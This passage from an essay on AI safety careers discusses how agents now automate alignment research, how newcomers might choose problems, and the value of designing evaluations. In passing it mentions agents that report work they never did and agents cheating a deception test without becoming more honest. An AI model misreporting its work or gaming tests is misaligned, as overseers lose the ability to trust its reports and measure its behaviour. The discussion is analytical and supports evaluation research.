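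People can also turn an open-ended aim into a score. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a model on conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke it into misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 5 used this score to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the score covers only ten failures and is a proxy for behaviour in real use. Still, once researchers had built the audit, an agent could work towards good behaviour in conversation, which is a much vaguer aim than a benchmark result.

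### What newcomers should choose

If agents can solve a benchmark problem in five days for $18,000, a person adds little by spending a year solving it. Wen and colleagues argue that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment more. Some newcomers are already choosing fields with this in mind. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated*, a May 2026 post by someone moving into AI safety, rates each field by how easily people can check its results and how much AI companies would gain from automating it. Agent foundations scored lowest on both. The writer leaned towards technical governance, evaluations and building up the field as "safer bets".

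The post is admittedly rough, and some of its ratings are doubtful. It gives interpretability full marks for feedback, although researchers spent much of 2024 improving autoencoder scores from which they learned little. It also ranks whole fields, though most fields contain both work that is easy to check and work that isn't. A job that is hard to automate may still be unimportant. One commenter thought the parts of alignment that are hardest to automate were also the most important, which would make choosing problems easier, but gave no evidence.

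Even if people should do more of the choosing, beginners are poorly prepared to start with it. Research taste is one of the slowest skills to learn, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even experts judge research directions well. Beginners also need to know what a sound experiment looks like before they supervise agents that report work they never did. These are strong reasons for beginners to keep doing well-defined projects as training, even when an agent could produce the result faster. They could run some experiments themselves, then predict the results of many more before having agents run them.

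Fewer people may be willing to pay for that training. The Information reported in July 2026 that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and that human internships at the company were likely to be scarce. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A finished paper is also weaker evidence of its author's skill now that agents can easily produce something that looks like one. Not every newcomer can afford to work the way OpenAI's researchers do. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI a day, or about $12,000 over twenty working days.

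The experiments give the most support to a third option, learning to turn a vague worry into a task that agents can attempt and people can check. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly advises researchers to focus on benchmarks, research proposals and models with planted flaws. Its author expects most research on making AI more capable to speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research gets clearer feedback.

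This work also suits a beginner better than choosing a field's priorities, because some of the feedback is quick. A beginner could write a test for one kind of deception, let agents try to pass it, and look at how they cheated. If the agents pass without becoming more honest, the test has failed, and the beginner has learned something about how deception differs from its measurable signs. But a test that agents can't cheat may still measure the wrong thing, so the beginner also needs someone to question whether it addresses the original concern.

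People who write tests can also fall into the streetlight effect, by defining only the problems that are easy to define. Agents would then make rapid progress on those problems and none on the rest. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. A newcomer who can produce even a few clear examples of such a failure may help more than one who writes another test for sycophancy.

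AI may eventually do this work too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would take a few examples of a new failure and build an evaluation from them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI meets that date, someone who begins two years of training in December 2026 will finish nine months after the system arrives, so newcomers have reason to prefer projects that teach them something useful within months.
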